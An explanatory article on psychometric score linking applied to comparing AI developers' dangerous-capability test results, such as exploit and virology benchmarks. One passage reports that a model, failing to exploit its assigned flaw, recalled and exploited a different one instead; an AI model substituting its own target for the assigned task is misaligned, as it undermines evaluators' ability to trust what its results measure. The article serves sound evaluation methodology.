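# Linking scores from different tests: from equating to expert judgement, and what each method allows for AI dangerous capability results

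## Five ways to link scores from different tests

Psychometrics is the science of measuring what people know and can do by testing them. One of its branches, linking, studies how to relate scores on one test to scores on another. American universities face this problem whenever some applicants send SAT scores and others send scores from the ACT, a rival admission test. AI developers face a similar problem when they test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, because they often use different sets of tasks.

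Suppose two developers each publish a score for cyberattack skills, from different tests, and the first developer's model scores higher. The two scores alone don't show which model is more dangerous, because the first model may be more capable or its tasks may have been easier. The statistician Paul Holland, of the US testing organisation Educational Testing Service, described the same ambiguity in tests of people, where the scores of two groups taking different tests depend on both the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the groups. His *A Framework and History for Score Linking* (2007) defines a link as a transformation from a score on one test to a score on the other. A link is useful for comparing test takers only if it adjusts for the difference in difficulty without removing the difference in ability.

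### What a test score consists of

A test's construct is the ability or property it is meant to measure, such as reading comprehension or skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Nobody observes a construct directly, so test makers write a specification, or blueprint, that sets the topics, the number and type of tasks, the intended difficulty and the scoring rules. Versions of a test that follow the same specification are called forms. Testing programmes need several forms mainly for security. In the First World War, the US Army made five forms of its Alpha intelligence test so that nobody could coach recruits on the questions. It assigned questions to the forms at random, but Holland recounts that Form B was still harder than the others.

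Statistics can correct for an accident of that sort, but not for a difference in what the tests measure. In a teaching module on equating, Kolen (2025) stresses that the procedure adjusts for differences in difficulty, not content. If one cyber test consists of finding flaws in web applications and another of moving through a company's network, no formula can turn a score on the first into a measure of the second skill.

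The score that a test taker gets on a particular day is the observed score. Another day, or another sample of tasks from the same specification, would have produced a somewhat different one. Psychometricians therefore imagine a true score, the average that the same test taker would get over endless repetitions, and treat each observed score as the true score plus an error. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences between test takers:

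reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

If a test's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance is 100. A reliability of 0.84 means that real differences account for 84 of those 100 units and error for the other 16, so the typical error is the square root of 16, or 4 points. Longer tests are usually more reliable, because lucky and unlucky tasks average out. Reliability also depends on who takes the test. In a group whose scores on the same test have a standard deviation of only 5, the same error of 4 points lowers reliability to 0.36 (9 units of real variance out of 25). A test that separates weak AI models from strong ones very well may therefore be unreliable for ranking three strong ones.

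Linking does not make an unreliable score more reliable. *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a chapter from the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, warns that scores from the less reliable of two tests keep their large margin of error when converted to the scale of the more reliable one, and that some users may overlook this.

### Three ways to collect the data

Researchers can separate the difficulty of two tests from the ability of the test takers only if the data from the tests have something in common. They can give both tests to the same test takers, randomly assign test takers to two groups so that the groups are alike, or give two unlike groups some of the same tasks.

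When one group takes both tests, any overall difference between its two sets of scores must come from the tests or from the circumstances of testing. This single-group design also yields the correlation between the tests, which is some evidence of whether they measure the same thing. However, people tire, the first test may reveal answers to the second, and months may pass between the two. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a chapter in the field's standard handbook, describes the common precaution of having half the group take the tests in the opposite order, so that researchers can estimate the effect of order.

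Virginia is a typical case. In 1997 it replaced one commercial achievement test, the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, with another, the Stanford 9, and the same students took both for a linking study. In some subjects the content differed too much for a link to mean much. In eighth-grade mathematics, the correlation between scores on the two tests was .81 in a representative sample of 596 students. The National Research Council considered this high but still a sign of substantive differences between the tests. Officials then compared the Stanford 9 results with the link's predictions from the previous year's Iowa scores. The match was close statewide but varied substantially between districts.

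In the equivalent-groups design, each person takes only one test. Researchers split a large group at random, often by alternating the two tests as they hand them out, and attribute any difference in the results to the tests. This avoids order effects and fatigue from taking a second test. But the design needs more people for the same precision, and it can't directly measure the correlation between the tests, because nobody takes both. Researchers also have a harder time ensuring the groups are equivalent if they take their tests at different times.

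The anchor design can link tests taken by groups that differ in ability. One group takes test A and a short test C, and the other takes test B and C. Their scores on C, the anchor, indicate how much the groups differ in ability, and the rest of the gap between the A and B scores is treated as a difference in difficulty. The SAT programme used an early version in 1941. The design is flexible, but it relies on assumptions that its data cannot test, because the first group never took B and the second never took A. The anchor must also cover the same content as the tests it connects, and it is usually less reliable because it is shorter.

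The usual objections to the single-group design are much weaker for AI models, because a fresh copy of a model does not tire and remembers nothing of an earlier test session. But the design requires common models, meaning AI models that someone has run on both task suites (a task suite is a set of tasks with its scoring rules), and there are very few of them. By comparison, in the Anchor Test Study, which the US Congress requested in the early 1970s to link eight reading tests, about 200,000 students took part in the phase that set national norms, and the linking phase used 21 samples of roughly 5,000 students each. The study cost a million dollars and was obsolete by the time it came out, mainly because the tests had changed. There is no comparable population of AI models from which to draw two random halves, and existing models are often closely related to one another.

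### Exact links and estimated links

Temperature is the standard illustration of a link. An American who reads that Paris is having a 35-degree heat wave can convert the figure with the formula

F = (9/5) × C + 32

Multiplying 35 degrees Celsius by nine fifths and adding 32 gives 95 degrees Fahrenheit. The conversion is exact because both scales measure temperature and the relation between them is fixed by definition. The same formula therefore works for the air in Paris, a cup of tea or a patient with a fever.

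Tests do not have such a formula. The National Research Council notes that even when two tests match perfectly in content and format, researchers can only estimate the link from a sample of test takers' scores, and the estimate always contains some error. *Coming to Terms*, the interim report from the same National Academies project, calls the temperature analogy only partial because measuring temperature is very simple compared with assessing reading or mathematics.

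That interim report distinguishes two ways a link can go wrong. It may be inaccurate because the study had too few test takers, in which case more data will help. It may also be inconsistent, meaning it comes out differently for different groups of people, and more data will only show that more clearly. For example, mathematics has counted for half of the combined SAT score but only a quarter of the summed ACT score, so a group that is relatively strong in mathematics does better on the SAT than its ACT scores would suggest. Moses attributes much of the difference in the table of matched scores between women and men, and across racial and ethnic groups, to this difference in weighting.

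### The five levels

Psychometricians distinguish five levels of linking. The names vary somewhat from author to author, and projection also goes by the name of prediction.

| Level | Definition | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Links two forms of one test, correcting for small differences in difficulty, so that users can treat the scores as interchangeable. | This year's form of an admission test and last year's |
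| Calibration | Places tests of the same construct on one scale although they differ in length, difficulty or precision. | A short screening test and the full-length version |
| Projection | Predicts scores on one test from scores on another by regression. The tests need not measure the same thing. | Forecasting a pupil's SAT score from the PSAT, a preliminary test taken about a year before |
| Statistical moderation | Matches the score distributions of different tests, so that scores with equal standing in some group count as comparable. | Putting each school's own test on a common scale with the help of a district-wide examination |
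| Social moderation | Has experts judge results from different tests against a shared standard. | Examiners agreeing on what work deserves a given grade in different examinations |

The calculation alone does not determine which level a link belongs to. One widely used procedure matches scores that have the same percentile rank. If 122 on one test and 257 on another both fall at the 75th percentile of the same population, 122 corresponds to 257. According to Holland, testing programmes use this procedure for equating, calibration and several weaker links. They also use it for concordances, which are tables of matched scores for two different tests of similar constructs. One concordance between the SAT and the ACT drew on more than 100,000 people who had taken both. The same calculation is used to link two forms of the SAT, but the SAT–ACT link is still a concordance, even with that much data,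 because the two tests follow different specifications. Judging what a published link is worth therefore requires looking at the tests and at how the data were collected.

### How the taxonomy developed

Most of the methods are older than the distinctions between them. By the early 1920s psychometricians could match the means and standard deviations of two tests, or their percentiles. In 1922 Thorndike and Otis each argued that regression was the wrong tool for making scores comparable. The need to equate forms of the same test became pressing later, after the SAT appeared in two forms in 1938.

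Much of the later argument took place in successive editions of the handbook *Educational Measurement*. In the 1951 edition, John Flanagan warned that a link depends on the group that supplied the data. He considered comparability for every type of group "strictly and logically impossible", even between forms of the same test. William Angoff took nearly the opposite position in *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores*, which first appeared as a chapter of the 1971 edition. He held that a proper conversion should not depend on the individuals whose scores were used to derive it, a condition psychometricians now call population invariance. The two positions can be reconciled, because Angoff's condition describes what equating aims at and Flanagan's warning describes what tends to happen when the tests are not alike enough. Angoff himself treated comparable scores on nonparallel tests separately.

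In the 1990s, American education officials wanted to compare results from different state tests with each other and with national standards, without making every child sit one national examination. Mislevy (1992), in *Linking Educational Assessments*, discussed how this might work and warned that statistical methods cannot make all tests comparable. Linn (1993), in *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments*, distinguished the five types in the table and explained that the inferences each type supports depend on the tests and how they are linked. The National Research Council drew on both works when Congress wanted to know whether an "equivalency scale" for existing tests was feasible. Its committee found that the literature still used the terms inconsistently. The committee adopted "linking" as the general word and reserved "equating" for forms built to the same blueprint.

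Holland and Dorans (2006), in *Linking and Equating*, the corresponding chapter of the handbook's fourth edition, reorganised the field into three families by purpose. Predicting gives the best forecast of one score from another. Scale aligning puts scores from two tests on a common scale, and includes calibration, concordances and most of what Mislevy and Linn had called statistical moderation. Equating produces interchangeable scores. The scheme understandably omits social moderation, since all three families are transformations of scores and a panel of judges does not compute a transformation.

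Linking terms are still used inconsistently, "calibration" most of all. Angoff used it for linking tests aimed at different levels of ability, such as successive school grades. Specialists in item response theory (IRT) use it for estimating the properties of individual tasks. IRT is a set of statistical models that give the chance of success on a task from the test taker's ability and the task's difficulty. Linn used "calibration" for linking tests that measure the same construct but differ in reliability or difficulty. Holland limited it to tests that differ only in reliability, and Moses avoids the word as ambiguous. A claim that someone has "calibrated" two AI task suites could therefore mean several different things.

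### Disagreement over the order

All of these frameworks put equating at the top, but they disagree on what belongs at the bottom. The National Research Council calls moderation, whether statistical or social, the weakest form of linking and considers it valid only for some very general comparisons. Holland's account of the framework he built with Dorans puts prediction at the least demanding end, along with a kind of scaling that gives tests of different constructs the same score distribution in a common population. Linn's abstract lists statistical moderation ahead of prediction, and social moderation last.

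Much of the disagreement comes from using different criteria. Holland and Dorans consider how much the two tests must have in common, and prediction requires nothing. It need not satisfy any of their five requirements for equating, and if the tests measure different things or one of them is unreliable, the forecast is just less accurate. The Research Council describes moderation as the method for tests with different specifications that were given to different, nonequivalent groups. Because both the tests and the groups differ, there is little evidence to show whether a high score came from an able group or an easy test.

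Prediction looks better by that measure because it has strict data requirements. The same people must take both tests before a researcher can fit the regression, and the researcher can then see how far off the forecasts are. Statistical moderation has no such check, although the link is easier to justify when all test takers also have scores on a good common measure, as in the version Holland describes. The Research Council's order is probably the safer guide for dangerous capability results. Two developers who have shared neither models nor tasks cannot fit a regression, even if regression requires little of the tests themselves, so they can only use some form of moderation.

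A single ranking also hides that the levels support different kinds of claim. Moses treats interchangeable scores, comparable scales and best predictions as separate goals. If the two developers' cyber tests were equated forms, a reader could, allowing for error, take the higher score to mean the more capable model. Calibration would also put the models on one scale, but with a wider margin of error for the model that took the less precise test. Projection would predict what the second model would probably have scored on the first developer's test. Predicting in the other direction takes a separate calculation, and neither prediction makes the two scores measures of the same thing. As Holland points out, universities predict first-year grades from admission scores, but nobody would regard the grades as equated with the test.

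Statistical moderation would allow the claim that two models, each taking a different test, do equally well relative to some group of models. That claim may change if the group changes. Social moderation would give a panel's judgement, for instance that the evidence for both models meets the same description of what an attacker could do with their help. This judgement might be closer to what a regulator wants to know than a well-estimated prediction of a test score, even though most psychometricians would rank it lower.

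Users of scores often ignore these differences. *Which assessment is harder*, published by the English examinations organisation Cambridge Assessment in its journal *Research Matters*, notes that no statistical adjustment can make scores from a physics examination and a history examination interchangeable. Universities nevertheless make offers that require A-level grades of AAB, and an A in history counts as much towards such an offer as an A in physics.

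## How dangerous capability tests differ between developers

AI developers publish the results of dangerous capability tests in system cards, which accompany new models and describe how the developer tested them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days apart in September 2026. Both companies have since announced newer models, in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), but the September cards can be compared closely because the companies used several of the same tests.

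### Three tests that both companies used

ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. An automatic grader counts how many of 16 steps towards full control the model completes. ExploitGym has 869 flaws in a wider range of software, including the Linux kernel, and gives no credit for partial progress. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio helped to develop, has multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, some with images. Several statements may be correct, and a model earns credit only if it picks all of the correct ones and no others.

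| | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: budget | 300 turns per attempt | Several levels of reasoning effort |
| ExploitBench: main score | Average steps per attempt: 11.80 of 16 | Steps completed in any of five attempts, with full marks for a complete exploit: 100% |
| ExploitGym: budget | 2 or 6 hours | No time limit, but a cap on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) |
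| Virology: human baseline | Average expert, 22.1% | Expert at about the 80th percentile, 31% |
| Virology: score | 58% | 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct |

On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1's average of 11.80 steps out of 16, or about 74%, is not directly comparable with Astra's 100%, because Anthropic and OpenAI score repeated attempts differently. Suppose a model makes five attempts at one flaw, completing all 16 steps once and 8 steps the other four times. Its average is (16 + 4 × 8) / 5 = 9.6 steps, or 60%, but it scores 100% under OpenAI's rule. Anthropic counted complete exploits in 222 of 410 attempts, ten for each of 41 flaws. If those successes were spread over all the flaws, Mythos 5.1 could also score 100% by OpenAI's method. Anthropic does publish a figure called "Cap%", but calculates it from three randomly chosen attempts, while OpenAI's "Cap Percent" uses five.

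The test conditions also differed. In half of its attempts, Anthropic had a program urge the model to continue whenever it stopped early, which raised the average from 11.80 to 12.61 steps. OpenAI suspects that Astra's score is too high because the model had read about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different one and used that instead. Astra's perfect score also limits linking, because a better model would get the same score and no conversion to another scale could recover the difference.

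Anthropic and OpenAI set their ExploitGym budgets in different units, time and tokens. A time limit favours models that generate text quickly, while a token limit favours models that need fewer tokens to solve a task. OpenAI also used an updated version of the benchmark that kept the model offline and prevented it from installing software. Both companies had an AI judge check that each exploit used the intended flaw, but Anthropic's judge was the same model that had taken the test. Anthropic's results are therefore hard to compare with the 42.4% success rate that Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports for Astra.

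Which model did better on the virology test depends on how the developer treats refusals. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that refuses a question may well be able to answer it. Mythos 5.1's 58% falls between Astra's two scores, which treat refusals differently. A third method leaves refused questions out, which would put Astra at roughly 60% on OpenAI's figures (55.8 divided by the 92.7% of questions it did not refuse). SecureBio used this method on a pre-release version of Astra and got 57.8%. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version of its model with the safeguards removed.

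How refusals are scored can decide whether a model reaches a developer's warning level. On another of OpenAI's biology tests, which has 60 questions about practical know-how, Astra scored 63% when refusals counted as failures and 90% when they counted as successes. OpenAI's warning level for that test is 80%.

Changes to the testing software can also change scores. Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology test to support newer models' reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (59% to 56%) but lower on the new one (55% to 59%). Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful for its assessment. That seems right. If so, a gap of three or four points between two developers' models is not meaningful either.

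### Tests that only one company used

Each company also relied on cyber tests that the other did not report. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to find and exploit flaws in 228 open-source projects without hints about where to look. In another test, the model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. OpenAI tested reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code, and set 22 challenges based on the kind of software it uses to contain its own models.

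These tests measure different skills, and the same model's results vary widely between them. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 Firefox attempts (98%), but reached the top grade on only 17 of about 830 targets (2%) in the open-source test. Astra solved 99% of the reverse engineering challenges within four attempts, but only 10 of the 22 containment challenges. A single "cyber score" for either model would depend heavily on which of these tests it included.

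Tests on the same subject can also involve different tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic both worked with the biotechnology firm Dyno Therapeutics on tests about AAV, a harmless virus used in gene therapy. OpenAI gave its model 5,000 variants with laboratory results and asked it to predict how well 1,100 others would package their DNA. Anthropic gave its model 1,000 variants and asked for the probability that each would assemble into a working shell. OpenAI's test probably depends more on how well the model learns from data, and Anthropic's more on what the model already knows about biology.

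Some of the most worrying evidence has no score. Experts at OpenAI told Astra to break into a widely used browser, gave it up to 64 subagents and supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. A regulator would want to know this, but the exercise produced no distribution of scores that could be statistically linked to other tests.

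### Relative capability, bottlenecks and threat simulations

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes three common types of assessment.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an earlier one. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks than a model its developer already considered safe to release, the developer can infer that the new model is safe enough too. A bottleneck assessment tests for an ability whose absence experts believe is holding attackers back, such as the laboratory skill a novice would need to grow a virus. A threat simulation acts out a large part of an attack. For instance, researchers might have novices do a harmless version of the laboratory work, let only some of them use the model, and measure how much more often those novices succeed.

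The three types of assessment support different conclusions. A relative assessment can show that one model is weaker than another, but a higher score does not show what an attacker could do with the stronger model. A bottleneck assessment depends on experts having identified the bottleneck correctly. A threat simulation does not depend on this, but it measures how people perform with a model, and the same model might help a novice a great deal and a specialist hardly at all. The Forum describes developers starting with relative assessments and moving to the more demanding types when they cannot rule out danger. It adds that bottleneck assessments and threat simulations are not always clearly distinct.

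The same test can serve more than one purpose. OpenAI uses the virology questions to test practical laboratory knowledge, a suspected bottleneck, but a developer could use them to check whether a new model is weaker than an old one. Anyone linking two sets of scores therefore has to know what each developer was trying to establish.

Some evidence suggests that different types of test can give different results. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the several stages of the work. These were separate studies, so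 differences in the participants or models may partly explain the contrast. Still, a test of written plans is not a substitute for a test of laboratory work.

Different developers' results may not come in comparable units. Anthropic had teams of people develop research plans with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Relating days of work to percentages on a virology test would require results on both for many models, and exercises with human teams are expensive to repeat.

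### What developers leave out

Anyone who wants to link two suites has to know how each developer ran its tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined how much of this information developers publish. They checked three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks that all three authors had helped to write. Under STREAM, a report should state, for instance, how many questions a test has, how the developer scored the answers, which version of the model took the test and how human experts did on it.

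For most of the tests, two of the three authors independently judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then met to settle disagreements, and they sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

Not every criterion applies to every test, so the totals vary. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for an o3 test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for one on long-form questions about biological risks. The best result for any Claude Opus 4 test was 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 of 19. Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. Among other things, Reed and colleagues found no example questions, no full account of elicitation (the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget used to bring out what a model can do) and no statement of which results would have led the company to a different conclusion.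 Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in November 2026, asking what biology results would have moved Mythos 5.2 into a higher risk category.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used some version of the virology test but reported their results differently. Only Google gave confidence intervals, and it was also the only one without a human baseline. OpenAI used an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. In that format o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so there seemed to have been no progress. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

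Both models scored 59% in the easier format, but one scored 44% and the other 35% in the harder format, so no table could convert scores from the easier format to the harder one. Scores in the easier format had probably reached their ceiling, although the question sets also differed slightly.

Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports, which were among the most detailed of their time and were all written before the standard existed. They had the impression that reporting was improving, and the September 2026 cards partly support this. OpenAI now uses the harder virology format and states the number of questions (322), the scoring rule and the number of experts behind the baseline (36). But Anthropic refers readers to its earlier cards for detailed descriptions of the automated tests for known biological weapons.

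### How scores change with the computing budget

A model often does better when it works on a task for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They gave models far more tokens than usual, summarised earlier work when it became too long for the model to read at once, and allowed repeated submissions. They tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with ten attempts at each task.

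| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
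| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the software benchmarks may have risen so little because the starting budgets were already large. HealthBench scores also hardly changed, though, even with a very small starting budget.

For cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues reused results from earlier tests at the Institute. One set consisted of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens. To see whether more would have helped, the researchers calculated how fast scores were still rising at this limit:

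rate = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log10(2)

The rate of improvement is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model's score rose from 59% to 60% over the last doubling of the budget, the rate would be 1 divided by 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2), or about 3.3 points. A rate below 1 point was treated as a sign that the score was levelling off. All ten models were above that at 50 million tokens, so the test had not shown the most they could do. In a second test, a simulated 32-step attack on a network with a limit of 100 million tokens, three of the five models were still improving at the limit.

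These cyber results come from a generous set-up, because the model was told whether it had completed the task. Such feedback can raise scores substantially. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, compared with 9.3 points without that feedback.

A larger budget usually raises newer models' scores more than older ones', so an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every score. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally continued. A link between two suites may therefore hold at one budget and fail at another, especially when the evaluator estimates it from older models and applies it to a new one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that developers publish scores for a range of budgets and compare models at matched ones. This would also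 help with linking, because an evaluator could then use scores obtained under similar conditions on both suites.

### An invented pair of suites

To compare the linking methods, suppose two developers each have their own task suite for cyber skill, X and Y, both scored from 0 to 100. An independent evaluator has run the same 20 models on both suites, keeping the conditions for each suite the same throughout.

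| | Suite X | Suite Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of the 20 common models | 50 | 30 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 15 |
| Score of a new model | 70 | Not tested |

The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.8, so models that do well on X mostly do well on Y, with some exceptions. The example does not specify whether X and Y contain the same kinds of task. Evaluators often have fewer than the twenty models that took both tests in this example. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, only five models took both of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests.

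The new model scored 70 on X under the same conditions as the common models. Suppose a regulator who has only worked with scores on Y wants to interpret this result. The regulator cannot treat it as a 70 on Y, because a score of 70 is 20 points above the common models' average on X but 40 points above their average on Y.

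## Equating: making scores interchangeable

The regulator who has only worked with suite Y wants to convert the new model's 70 on suite X into a score that can be used in place of a real score on Y. Equating is the only kind of linking that produces such a score. When the forms of an admission test have been equated, for example, a university can use applicants' scores without knowing which form each applicant took.

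### Two ways to convert a score

Linear equating treats two scores as equivalent if they lie the same number of standard deviations above or below the average of the same group:

y = mean_Y + (SD_Y / SD_X) × (x − mean_X)

Here x is a score on suite X and y is the equivalent on suite Y. The 20 common models averaged 50 on X, so a score of 70 is 20 points above average. The standard deviation on X is also 20, which puts the new model one standard deviation above the group. On Y the average is 30 and one standard deviation is 15 points, so the equivalent score is 45:

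y = 30 + (15 / 20) × (70 − 50) = 45

The formula matches only the averages and standard deviations of the two suites, so it can give impossible scores near the ends of the scale. A score of 0 on X becomes −7.5 on Y, which no model can get. A perfect 100 on X becomes only 67.5 on Y, and a score of 80 on Y corresponds to about 117 on X.

Equipercentile equating avoids impossible scores by matching the whole distribution:

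y = G⁻¹(F(x))

F(x) is the share of the group that scored at or below x on suite X, and G⁻¹ gives the score on suite Y with the same share at or below it. A score of 70 on X is one standard deviation above the average. If the scores on both suites follow a bell curve, about 84% of models score at or below 70 on X, and the score with the same share on Y is 45, so the two formulas agree. They disagree when the distributions have different shapes, for example when many models score near the top of X but not of Y.

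Twenty models are too few to form a smooth curve. If 16 of them scored below 70 on X, the equivalent score on Y lies somewhere between the 16th and 17th lowest scores. If those two scores are 41 and 47, the data are not enough to tell whether 70 corresponds to 42 or to 46. Testing programmes deal with such gaps by smoothing the distributions. Moses explains that this reduces random error but introduces some bias.

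Puhan (2011) found that score conversions based on fewer than 25 or 50 test takers had large random errors even after smoothing, and that smoothing was unlikely to remove the bias from an unrepresentative group. The study's abstract appears in *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). A set of 20 AI models is also small, and it is not a random sample of any larger population.

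### Six requirements

Neither formula depends on what the tests contain. If Y had been a virology test on which the same models averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 15, the linear formula would also have given 45. One could even align two columns of random numbers, although, as Moses notes, the result would predict nothing. To know whether 45 is an equated score, the regulator has to look at how the developers built and ran the two suites.

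Holland and Dorans set five requirements for equating. Moses includes equal testing conditions as well, which makes six:

1. The two tests measure the same construct.
2. Test takers take them under the same conditions, with the same instructions, timing, aids and scoring.
3. The tests are equally reliable, and their reliability is high.
4. It makes no difference to test takers at any given level of ability which test they take. Psychometricians call this equity.
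5. The conversion comes out the same whichever group supplies the data (population invariance).
6. Converting a score from X to Y and back again returns the original score (symmetry).

Symmetry is the easiest requirement to meet because it depends only on the formula. The linear formula meets it, but regression does not. The linear formula converts 70 on X to 45 on Y, and exchanging X and Y converts 45 back to 50 + (20/15) × 15 = 70.

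Equal conditions must also cover things the test maker does not fully control, such as how much depends on the result and how test takers prepare. Small changes can have a large effect on scores. In 1984 the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of what pupils know and can do, changed several details of its reading test. The 1986 results then showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds. According to the National Research Council, follow-up studies found a number of very small effects that together made a substantial difference, but no single cause.

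Population invariance is partly a check on the other requirements. In *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, Dorans and Holland (2000) proposed an index of how far a conversion departs from invariance.

### Who gains from a noisy test

A student who expects to fail an examination and can choose between two equally difficult forms should take the less reliable one. Its larger error gives a better chance of an undeserved pass, and an undeserved low score does little harm to someone who was going to fail anyway. The National Research Council calls this story part of the lore of equating and says its main purpose is to draw attention to the more common situation in which test takers have no choice and some of them get the less reliable form.

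AI developers usually select or write their own test suites. A developer wants its model to stay below a danger threshold, so a noisy test is attractive because random error could give the model a score below the threshold even if its true ability is above it.

Suppose the regulator sets a threshold of 40 on the scale of suite Y, and the typical measurement error is 4 points on X and 6 points on Y. Conversion multiplies differences on X by 0.75, so the error on X becomes 3 points on Y's scale. A developer's model would average 43 on that scale over many repetitions of either suite, so it is above the threshold. If errors follow a bell curve, the model still has a 16% chance of scoring below 40 with X and a 31% chance with Y. The developer nearly doubles its chance of a reassuring result by picking the noisier suite, even though the conversion is right on average.

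Selective reporting would make this worse. If the developer tested the model three times and published only the lowest score, the chances would rise to about 40% on X and 67% on Y, assuming the errors in the three tests were independent.

A regulator could reduce the incentive by requiring the score plus one typical error to stay below 40. The model would then have to score below 37 after conversion from X, or below 34 on Y, and its chance of passing a single test would fall to about 2% on X and 7% on Y. A safer model with a true score of 35 would pass about 75% of the time on X but only 43% of the time on Y, the noisier suite. Developers of safe models would therefore have a reason to prefer precise suites, although equity would still fail.

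### Lord's theorem

The psychometrician Frederic Lord introduced the idea of equity and defined it very strictly. For test takers with the same ability, converted scores from X must have the same distribution as scores on Y, with the same average, spread and shape. In 1980 Lord proved that no conversion can achieve this unless both tests are free of measurement error or the two are strictly parallel, meaning indistinguishable. *First-order and Second-order Equity in Equating* (Brennan, 2010) repeats the resulting saying that equating is "either impossible or unnecessary", because error-free tests do not exist and indistinguishable ones need no conversion.

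No relabelling of the scores can increase their error without also changing where the models fall on the scale. In the invented suites, converted scores from X have a typical error of 3 points, and scores on Y have one of 6. To give the converted scores the same error as scores on Y, the evaluator would have to double the slope of the conversion from 0.75 to 1.5. That would also double the distances between models, and the new model's 70 would become 60 instead of 45.

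van der Linden (2019), in *Lord’s Equity Theorem Revisited*, found an incorrect statistical assumption in Lord's proof. The theorem itself survives, because it also follows from the fact that test scores come in discrete steps.

Testing programmes routinely equate forms despite the theorem, and most psychometricians treat the requirements as ideals to approximate. Moses describes them as aspirational. The Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) calls equity a tenet of equating rather than a requirement.

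How close a conversion comes to the ideal depends largely on reliability. Brennan distinguishes two weaker versions of equity. First-order equity requires that test takers of equal ability get the same average score after conversion, whichever test they take. Second-order equity also requires their scores to have the same variance. If two tests measure the same construct and are equally reliable, a linear conversion between them achieves first-order equity. It also achieves second-order equity if measurement error is equally large at every level of ability.

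The reliabilities of the invented suites follow from the errors assumed above:

reliability of X = 1 − 4² / 20² = 0.96

reliability of Y = 1 − 6² / 15² = 0.84

Both versions of equity therefore fail. A model with a true score of 70 on X would average 45 after conversion. If it took Y, it would average about 44, assuming that the suites measure the same construct. The averages differ because error makes up more of the spread on Y, so matching the observed standard deviations slightly exaggerates the distances between models. This one-point gap hardly matters, but the difference in error variance is much larger, at 9 for converted scores against 36 for scores on Y.

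Curved conversions, which equipercentile methods usually produce, generally satisfy neither version exactly, even when the tests are equally reliable. Brennan shows that they tend to come closer as reliability rises, which is the main argument for requiring high reliability as well as equal reliability.

### A separate conversion for each level of ability

Lord's theorem assumes that the same conversion applies to everyone, an assumption van der Linden has proposed dropping. In his method, local equating, the tester estimates each person's ability, works out how scores on X and Y would be distributed among people of that ability, and converts the person's score by matching the two distributions. Equity requires the distributions to match at each level of ability, so a set of such conversions satisfies it by construction. In his 2019 article he concludes that, without the single-conversion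 assumption, two forms can always be equated as long as they measure the same ability, even if they differ in reliability or length.

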